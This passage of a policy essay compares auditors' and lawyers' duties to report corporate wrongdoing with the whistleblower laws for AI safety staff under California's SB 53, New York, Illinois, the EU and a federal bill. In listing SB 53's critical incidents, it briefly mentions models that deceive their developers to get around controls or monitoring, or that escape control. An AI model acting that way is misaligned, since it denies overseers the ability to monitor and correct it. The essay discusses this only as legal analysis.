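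That is one alleged failure for about every four reports. The earlier review suggests that the ratio was worse at the start. Auditors had made only six reports, and SEC staff had identified seven other cases in which an auditor might have been required to report. The staff decided that four of these involved no reportable illegal act, but the other three became enforcement cases. These comparisons include only the failures the SEC knew about.

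John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the count, thought it showed neglect. "The numbers are abysmal," he wrote in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accountants' professional body, thought the most likely explanation was that managers or directors usually dealt with an illegal act once the auditor told them about it, but it had not studied the question.

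### Who exposes corporate fraud

Another way to judge the duties is to start from known frauds and ask who brought them to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) did this for American companies with more than $750 million in assets in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004, then removed those against smaller or foreign companies, those that judges had dismissed, most of those that had settled for less than $3 million, and several other types. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They are "alleged" because the cases settled before any verdict.

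For each fraud, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it. A research assistant and at least one author classified each case separately, and the authors repeated the classification a year later. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the Enron fraud, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when she became known.

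The companies' own directors or managers had revealed some of the frauds. The authors set these aside and calculated shares for the 152 that someone else exposed:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
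| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Law firms suing for shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

With more weight given to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines, the auditors' share of frauds exposed fell to 7% and the media's rose to 24%. Auditors exposed fewer frauds than journalists did, even though they had a legal duty to report throughout the period and better access to the books.

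The share of frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24% after the reforms of 2002. The study links this to a new auditing standard on fraud, which the profession approved that October. Section 10A had already been in force for six years, so the duty to report appears to have achieved little until auditors were also pressed to look harder. But other changes came at the same time, including the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the creation of the PCAOB. The 24% is also only about nine frauds, by the study's figures.

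Dyck and colleagues also tested the idea that gatekeepers benefit from a reputation for honesty. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud and about 5% at large companies generally. In most cases the company ended the relationship. Audit firms with more frauds among their clients were less likely to win new clients, but firms that had exposed a fraud gained no significant advantage. An auditor therefore did best if the fraud never came out, and next best if somebody else revealed it. Only about sixteen auditors exposed a fraud, but the result goes against the premise that their reputation protects auditors who speak up.

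Employees who blew the whistle fared worse. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of all employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud on the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The study that compared these industries found no sign that rewards produced more baseless lawsuits.

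The study cannot show how many frauds auditors prevented, because a fraud that a company corrects early never leads to a lawsuit. It also gives no separate figure for companies' own lawyers.

### Why a low count could mean success or neglect

Few reports to the SEC could mean that companies fix most problems when professionals raise them, or that professionals rarely report the problems that companies leave alone. An invented example shows how both can lead to the same count:

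| In one year | Companies listen | Auditors keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Serious illegal acts that auditors notice | 400 | 400 |
| Acts the company corrects after an internal report | 392 | 240 |
| Acts left uncorrected | 8 | 160 |
| Reports to the SEC | 8 | 8 |
| Uncorrected acts the SEC doesn't hear about | 0 | 152 |

A third possibility is that the auditors noticed only eight illegal acts because they hadn't looked carefully or because managers had hidden the rest.

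Lawyers' reports are even harder to count, because a lawyer can do everything Part 205 requires without changing anything or leaving a public trace. Koniak and colleagues discuss Spiegel, a catalogue retailer that in 2002 withheld its annual report for months because its auditor was about to warn that it might not survive. Its lawyers told the company it had to file, but when it still did not, they neither withdrew nor told the SEC. Part 205 had not yet taken effect, but it would not have required them to do either.

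Several kinds of data would help to show which explanation is right:

- **Earlier warnings in exposed frauds.** When a fraud comes out through a journalist or an employee, investigators could check whether a lawyer or auditor had already seen the evidence and what they did with it. This would make the duties look worse than they are, since frauds that internal reports had stopped would not be in the sample.
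- **Counts of internal reports.** Companies could tell the SEC in confidence how many reports went to the chief legal officer and the audit committee, and how each one ended. The SEC dropped its proposal to make lawyers keep such records, so many companies may have nothing to count.
- **Random checks of audit files.** PCAOB inspectors could look for suspected illegal acts in a random sample of files, including those of companies with no known problem, and see whether the auditor followed them up. Privilege would generally prevent a similar check of lawyers' files.
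- **A comparison group.** Researchers could compare companies under a duty with similar companies that were not.

The effect of Part 205 is especially hard to isolate, because the rule began to apply to every issuer on the same day, soon after several other reforms. No study seems to have tested whether the rule reduced fraud or changed what lawyers do.

The evidence on auditors doesn't fully fit either explanation. SEC cases show that some auditors stayed silent when they should have reported, and Dyck and colleagues show why they might. Neither source shows how many problems companies fixed after a private warning. For lawyers, the only support for one explanation is anecdotes, and the only support for the other is the absence of enforcement.

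### What happened to Bio-Rad's general counsel

Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of laboratory products. His case is unusually well documented because he sued. The Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) sets out the facts in the light most favourable to him, as an appeal court must after a jury verdict in his favour.

An outside lawyer had told the board in 2011 that employees in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia were breaking the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials and requires them to keep accurate books. He had found warning signs in China but no improper payments. Wadler later found that documents for sales in China were missing. When he obtained some 160 sets, about 30% matched a scheme an employee had described, in which the company added free products to shipments without listing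 them on the cover sheets. He testified that he told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, about possible bribery, and that Schwartz said he would do nothing about it.

On 8 February 2013 Wadler sent a memo directly to the audit committee. He wrote that he had not yet discussed his concerns with senior managers because they must have known what was happening. The committee let him hire the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell to investigate. The committee's chairman told Schwartz about the memo on 20 February, and two days later Schwartz told the head of human resources that Wadler had been acting "a little bizarre" and that he might put Wadler on leave. By March, Schwartz wanted him gone but thought he had to stay until the company settled with the government over the other countries.

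Davis Polk reported on 4 June that it had found no evidence of a violation in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later. Bio-Rad eventually paid the government $55 million over conduct in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia, but nothing over China.

The directors had responded in much the way Part 205 sets out. They took the report seriously and got an answer from outside lawyers. But this did not protect the person who made it, and the chief executive he had bypassed could still dismiss him.

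At trial in 2017, Bio-Rad argued that it had fired Wadler for poor performance and bad relations with management, and that he had written the memo to protect his job. The jury disagreed and awarded him $2.96 million for lost earnings, which the judge doubled under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and $5 million in punitive damages. The total was nearly $11 million before interest.

The appeal in February 2019 removed part of the award. Wadler had made three claims:

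1. **Sarbanes-Oxley.** Section 806 protects employees who report certain frauds or a breach of an SEC "rule or regulation". The trial judge had told the jury that the foreign bribery law counted as such a rule. The Ninth Circuit held that a statute passed by Congress is not an SEC rule, and set the verdict aside. It left the trial judge to decide on a new trial, because a properly instructed jury could still have found for Wadler. The SEC has its own rule against falsifying company books, for example.
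2. **Dodd-Frank.** The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that this Act protects only people who report to the SEC. Wadler had reported only inside the company, so he lost the doubling.
3. **California law.** The state forbids employers to fire people for reasons that violate public policy. The court upheld this verdict.

Wadler kept nearly $8 million. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, a retrial would add little and his legal fight was probably over, more than five years after Bio-Rad dismissed him.

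The case showed that federal law does not protect every report lawyers are required to make. Part 205 requires them to report breaches of fiduciary duty, for instance, but section 806 covers such breaches only when they also involve a fraud or rule violation on its list. The strongest federal protection, Dodd-Frank, covers only lawyers who go to the SEC, which Part 205 permits but does not require. A lawyer who does only what Part 205 requires may therefore have to rely on state law for protection.

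State law has not always protected lawyers who object to wrongdoing. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), an in-house lawyer said his company had fired him for objecting to the sale of defective kidney dialysis equipment. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he could not sue for retaliatory discharge, partly because lawyers already had a professional duty to act in such cases and so did not need the protection as an incentive. On that view, a lawyer with a duty to report has less protection than an employee who chooses to speak. The reasoning assumes that professionals obey a duty whatever the consequences for them, and the evidence on auditors gives little support for that.

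### Awards for people already bound to report

Dodd-Frank also lets the SEC pay whistleblowers. If their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. But the rules that the SEC adopted in 2011 exclude much of what lawyers, auditors and compliance staff learn at work:

- Lawyers generally cannot receive an award for information from privileged communications or from representing a client. They can if Part 205 or a state ethics rule would allow them to disclose it.
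- Outside auditors generally cannot receive an award for what they learn about a client during a legally required audit.
- Compliance and internal audit staff generally cannot receive an award for what they learn in their jobs. The same applies to directors and officers who hear of a violation from someone else or through the company's system for reporting problems.

The reasons for restricting awards differ by profession. Companies would be less willing to consult lawyers who could earn an award by reporting what they heard. Auditors already have to report under section 10A, and an award might tempt an auditor to let the company miss its chance to fix the problem. Compliance staff run the internal system, so paying them to go straight to the SEC would encourage them to bypass it. Because an award is a percentage of the penalty, it also gives someone who discovers a small fraud some reason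 to let it grow.

The SEC's exclusion of compliance staff, directors and officers from awards has three exceptions. They can receive an award if they reasonably believe that going to the agency is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their supervisor. The 120-day exception works as a deadline for the company, although it is much longer than the one business day in section 10A.

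The SEC has paid awards under these exceptions. In 2014 it awarded more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who reported a violation internally and went to the SEC after the company did nothing for 120 days. In 2015 it awarded between $1.4 million and $1.6 million to a compliance officer who had acted to prevent imminent harm to the company or investors.

Lawyers can also earn an award for a disclosure that Part 205 permits. That might persuade some to use a permission that earlier lawyers in New York and Texas rarely used. Some members of the bar object to lawyers seeking these awards. In 2013 the New York County Lawyers' Association advised that New York lawyers generally could not ethically seek an award for informing on a client, because the prospect of payment would set the lawyer's interests against the client's.

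## What AI safety staff may and must report today

At the end of 2026, a safety researcher at a frontier developer has several legal rights to report a serious danger, but no AI law requires them to report it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers since September 2025, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws put duties on companies and give rights to employees, whereas Part 205 puts a duty on the individual lawyer.

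### Who may report under California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, in late January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer, and xAI was the only other known frontier developer.

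The strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and harm follows.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
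- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

It is not clear how many people this covers. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that anyone who works on information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a developer's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then employees near the edge of the definition cannot be sure whether it covers them.

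SB 53 does not protect contractors who report dangers. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's coverage, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Developers often use contractors for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave before the public can, so the law leaves out some of the people best placed to find a danger.

### Which reports California protects

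A developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's larger change was to protect reports of danger. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected employees who reported a breach of the law, but not those who reported a dangerous plan that was legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that users can easily get it to help make a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 did not protect a tester who told the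 government about it.

SB 53 fills that gap only for catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

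LawAI objects that nobody can estimate the harm from a new kind of risk precisely enough to know whether it meets the act's threshold. Under the act's wording, a danger likely to kill 49 people does not qualify. Nor does one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents, a huge cyberattack that a person directs, or a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. LawAI raised the last example against an earlier draft of the act.

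The rule on reporting violations is easier to use because the employee doesn't have to estimate how many people could die. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who sees the company skip a test required by its framework can therefore report a violation of the law. Section 1102.5 protects such reports by any employee in California, whether or not they work on safety.

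SB 53 protects employees who report a danger if they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, the public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' incident reports and must also let the public report incidents. An employee who told the office about a danger that broke no law could not rely on the act for protection.

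A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester who sends the attorney general technical details of a dangerous but lawful model has SB 53's protection against retaliation by the employer, but may not have this federal immunity.

### The anonymous channel and the board

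A large frontier developer must also provide a process for covered employees to report dangers and violations anonymously. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in the reports.

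This is the closest thing in American AI law to up-the-ladder reporting. A lawyer who gets no "appropriate response" must personally go to the directors, while an employee under SB 53 reports once and the company must pass the report on to them. That is easier for the employee, and the directors will hear of the concern even if the employee is too nervous to press it. But nobody has to decide whether the company's response was good enough, so a company can comply by telling its directors every quarter that it has looked at the report and plans to do nothing.

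The timetable is also slow for an industry that releases models every few months. If "quarter" means a calendar quarter, a company could brief its directors on 2 January and not again until 30 June. An employee's report from 3 January could then take almost six months to reach the directors, and the company could have released the model long before. An auditor, by contrast, has to inform the audit committee as soon as practicable.

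LawAI also found that SB 53's wording lets an employee use the anonymous channel on a good-faith belief but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who sincerely but carelessly reports a danger could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

An employee who does have a claim is in a fairly strong position. They must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can stop the retaliation during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. The state's own penalty is much weaker. According to LawAI, the Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. The maximum for other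 breaches of SB 53 is $1 million.

Lawyers' reports under Part 205 have left almost no public record, but employee reports under SB 53 should leave a little more. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised figures on the employee reports the office has reviewed. The figures will not include reports that stayed inside the companies.

### What the company must tell the state

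The company itself must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company fails to report.

Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but nobody has yet tried, the company has no incident to report. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model, and must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. The company writes these summaries, and SB 53 does not require them to mention that a tester disagreed. LawAI's main criticism is that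 the act places the responsibility for disclosing such a danger on employees. But SB 53 only permits them to speak, so covered employees who stay silent do not violate it.

The company's duty also depends on what its staff tell it. A developer can hardly report a model's deception within 15 days of "discovering" it if the only engineer who noticed said nothing. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, and it does not require the company to search for incidents, whereas section 10A requires auditors to search for illegal acts.

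### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state legislature repealed its original version and replaced it with one that borrows much of SB 53's wording. The new version gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by postponing its conclusion.

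The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill banned retaliation against employees who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Dropping the ban mattered less than it might have in California, because New York's general whistleblower law, which does not mention AI, is broader. According to LawAI, it protects contractors as well as employees, and covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. A safety tester in New York may therefore have more freedom to report a danger than one in San Francisco.

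Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also allows 72 hours to report an incident. Its whistleblower section copies California's almost word for word, including the definition of a covered employee and the anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 already requires this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, presents it as going beyond California's approach. Illinois does add its emergency management agency to the list of those an employee may tell.

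Illinois's new act leaves out the parts of SB 53 that help an employee in court, such as the rules on proof, temporary orders and legal fees. It also creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty. An employee who faced retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. That is a reasonable fallback, since it protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The new act may also contain a drafting error, because it exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the section on employee reports is section 20.

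The main new feature of the Illinois act is an outside audit. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report. This resembles a financial audit, but without the final step in section 10A. The auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. The act doesn't require an auditor who finds a catastrophic danger to tell anyone else.

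### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places safety requirements on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff by the research organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the requirements in August 2026.

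Companies that signed the code must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The deadline is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send further reports at least every four weeks.

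The signatories also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive adds protection that employees can enforce. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act for people whose contracts are governed by EU law, so it protects a researcher in Dublin but generally not a colleague in San Francisco. Employees may report through the AI Office's online tool but, as in the United States, they do not have to.

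### Three kinds of provision

| | Duty on the company | Right of the employee | Duty on the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Large developers must run an anonymous channel and share reports with directors | Safety staff may report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | None |
| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | None to report | Any employee may report a breach of the law | None |
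| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | None in the act, but the state's general law applies | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same deadlines as New York. Large developers must run an anonymous channel and, from 2028, pay for a yearly audit | Safety staff may report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | None |
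| EU code of practice and Whistleblowing Directive | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Staff may report systemic risks and breaches of the AI Act | None |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | None to report | Staff and contractors may report certain dangers and breaches of federal law | None |

The last column of the table is empty. California and Illinois both require developers to notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under the state's whistleblower section, but neither section imposes any responsibilities on employees.

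A company can still make reporting part of someone's job, and can dismiss a tester who hides a bad result. But employees owe that duty to the company, which can narrow it or choose not to enforce it, whereas a lawyer's duty under Part 205 doesn't depend on the client's wishes. At a developer that has sold shares to the public, an in-house lawyer who finds evidence that the company has misled investors about a model must report it, but the researcher who ran the tests and knows much more about the model has no such duty.

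### When reporting danger is the job

Most whistleblower laws are designed for people who come across wrongdoing while doing other work, but safety staff are paid to look for danger. If a tester writes in a routine evaluation that a model is too dangerous to release, and the company dismisses her a month later, the company may argue that she was doing her ordinary work and not blowing the whistle.

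A serious reason for treating the two differently is that employers have to be able to judge the work they pay for. If every unfavourable test result were a protected disclosure, a developer that dismissed a careless tester could be sued over any such result she had reported. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), which held that the Constitution does not protect public employees from employer discipline for what they say as part of their official duties.

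The argument for protecting safety staff's ordinary reports is that people whose job is to find problems find most of them. A law that excludes those reports protects an accountant who overhears something about a model but not the person who tested it. It also gives safety staff a reason to go to the government first, because a report outside the usual channels looks more like whistleblowing.

Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing as part of their job varies by jurisdiction. California's Section 1102.5 protects a report of lawbreaking "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". US federal employees who report wrongdoing in the course of their work have had to prove actual retaliation, a harder standard than other federal whistleblowers face. A bill from Senators Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat,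 would remove the difference by requiring these employees to prove only that the disclosure contributed to the agency's action against them, according to a release that Capitol Releases reproduces.

SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger doesn't mention job duties. A developer could argue that the legislature knew how to include such a phrase and chose not to, so reports made as part of an employee's job aren't protected. The employee has the better argument, because the act defines covered employees by their responsibility for these risks, and excluding their ordinary work would leave little to protect. But this argument is untested, and it matters most for the reports SB 53 was meant to add, those about dangers that break no law.

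Even a clear rule would leave disputes about motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and that the company gave a different reason, which she denies. Kodama and Chen advise laboratory staff to consult a lawyer before using even an internal channel. Their advice is sensible, but it is odd that staff should need a lawyer before telling their employer about a danger.

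### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025 Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies nationwide when they report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. No nondisclosure agreement, private arbitration clause or other contract could take these rights away. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses.

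The bill would protect reports of AI-related breaches of federal law and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders, including foreign governments, steal AI technology. It would also protect reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase about how the company responded. Under the current wording, they argue, an employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might take years to settle its meaning. A company could also point to any response, however superficial, as proof that the employee had no protection. The federal Whistleblower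 Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer responded, and courts have had three decades to interpret it.

The objection about proof is somewhat overstated. The bill protects an employee who reasonably believes there has been a violation, so someone who is honestly and reasonably wrong about the company's response should still be protected. The phrase also has a purpose, because safety testing constantly turns up dangers, and a company that is already fixing one might fairly complain if staff could immediately report it to Congress.

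A literal reading of the bill creates a worse problem for reports inside the company. If an employee tells her manager about a danger the day after she finds it, the company has not had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure for her to report yet. The bill could therefore protect her second report but not her first. Part 205 uses similar words only to settle how far up the company a lawyer must report, but in this bill they would help decide whether an employee has any protection for reporting. If Congress wants to give companies time to fix a danger, it could protect reports both inside and outside the company but require the inside report before the outside one.

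Gitau and colleagues propose other changes to the bill. It covers only breaches of federal law, so an engineer who reported that a developer had broken SB 53 might have no federal protection. It would also leave out researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models under a partnership rather than a paid contract, though these researchers may see the company report test results selectively. It sets no penalty for retaliation beyond what the company would have to pay the employee. The bill also offers no whistleblower awards like the SEC's, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

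The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has wide support but has made no progress. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions rather than the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in favour of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

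### Federal bills that would override the states

Other proposals in Washington could weaken the state laws before Congress replaces them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that have them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties questioned the order's legal basis, and that Florida's Ron DeSantis said an executive order cannot block states. Under SB 53's own terms, however, a federal statute can displace it.

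In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. They then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. Trahan's office said the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

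*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) cites a Politico report that, after the November elections, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

An override might reach the states' whistleblower provisions as well as their rules for companies. If it did, California's safety staff would lose their protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They would still be protected if they reported a developer that broke the new federal rules, because section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal as well as state law. If Congress passed both bills, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the same report in every state, and its failure to cover state law would matter less.

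### What the companies have promised

Before these laws, what employees could say depended largely on their contracts. In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent the reports it protects, but it doesn't forbid agreements never to criticise the company in public.

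The European code sets a common minimum for comparing the main developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all committed to maintain channels for raising concerns, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and tell workers every year about their whistleblower policy. They have also agreed to keep the people who manage risk independent and give them incentives to estimate it correctly, which is a weaker version of the auditor's independence rules. Meta has made none of these commitments through the code. California requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel whether or not they signed the code.

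SB 53 can make a developer's own promises legally binding. If a large developer writes into its published safety framework that staff may take a disagreement about a model to the board, it has to keep that promise or risk a penalty of up to $1 million, and any employee in California may report a breach with legal protection. Developers can change their frameworks, however, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The rule also gives developers a reason to be vague, because employees can more easily identify a breach when a framework promises a particular test by a particular date than when it promises "appropriate" testing.

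The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer would not break the law just by ignoring it. An employee who reported the failure therefore could not rely on the protection for reporting violations of law. For protection in California, they would have to show a catastrophic danger or identify a law that the company had broken.

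## Who at an AI company would have to report, about what, and to whom

No AI law requires individual researchers to report a danger, so anyone who wants such a duty has to work out its terms. The version below is a design exercise that no legislature appears to be considering. It takes its outline from Part 205 and section 10A. It also borrows from work on outside evaluators, company reporting and whistleblower rights, though none of that work proposes a duty on staff.

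### Who would have the duty

The widest version of the duty would bind every employee, including an engineer not considered safety staff who notices that a log has stopped recording. But most employees cannot tell a danger from an odd test result, and managers would have a reason to keep safety discussions away from all of them. A right to report suits people outside safety work better than a duty, and California already lets every employee report a breach of the law.

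The narrowest reporting duty would bind only the people who sign a model's safety report or risk assessment. They would be few and easy to identify. David Robinson held a job like this at OpenAI, overseeing the safety reports on 12 major launches before he resigned in protest in October 2026, according to the blogger thezvi. But signers know only what their colleagues tell them. A manager could keep a bad result from the signer, or give the job to someone who asks few questions.

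A duty on all safety staff would cover the people who see the raw results. SB 53's term "covered employee" is a poor basis for defining safety staff, because it is unclear how many people it includes. A law could instead list kinds of work: testing models for dangerous abilities, running the systems that monitor and contain them, protecting their weights, and writing the safety reports. The company would keep a register of the people who do this work and tell each of them about the duty. The duty should depend on the work rather than the register, because a company could otherwise exempt an awkward employee by leaving them off the list.

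The best arrangement is probably to give safety staff a duty to report and also require the signers, before signing, to ask the people who ran the tests, in writing, whether the report leaves out anything important. Auditors already get a signed letter of this kind from a client's managers. A tester who had a bad result and answered "no" would be lying, which is harder than keeping quiet and easier to prove.

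Under Part 205, a junior lawyer can fulfill the reporting duty by passing the evidence to a supervisor. Safety staff should report directly to a senior safety officer and copy their supervisor, because the supervisor may well be the person who decided to discount the result. The officer would then receive some reports that a supervisor could have resolved quickly.

It is harder to decide whether the duty should cover outside testers. Gitau and colleagues want federal whistleblower protection to cover anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The same definition could extend the reporting duty to contract red-teamers and independent evaluators. But a developer might then prefer testers who tend to find few problems. It would be safer to limit outsiders' duty to telling the developer's safety officer, and to leave the later steps to employees.

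### Why safety staff have less to go on

The lawyer who found the side letter could check the draft accounts against accounting rules on when a company may book a sale, and could draw on decades of court decisions about what "material" means. Auditors also work from published standards. Both professions still need judgement, but mostly to decide whether the facts fit a rule that someone else has written.

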